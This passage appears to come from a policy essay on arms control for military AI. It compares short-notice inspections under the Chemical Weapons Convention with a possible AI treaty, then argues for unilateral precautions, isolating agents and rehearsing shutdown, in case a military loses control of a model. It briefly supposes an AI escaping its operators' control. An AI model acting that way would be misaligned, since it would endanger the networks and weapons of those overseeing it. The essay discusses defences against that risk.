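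For those sites, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has used this power in more than a quarter of a century. A wrong accusation is embarrassing, and the accused country can demand an inspection in return. An AI treaty could give each side a fixed number of such inspections a year, with no accusation needed. Even so, it is hard to imagine either government letting the other's inspectors examine its most secret military computers while both expect AI to decide the next war.

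Some precautions don't depend on inspection. A military that loses control of a model endangers its own networks and weapons first, so it has reason to isolate its agents and rehearse a shutdown even if its rival does neither. For example, the United States installed locks on nuclear weapons in the 1960s without waiting for a treaty or for proof that the Soviets had done the same.
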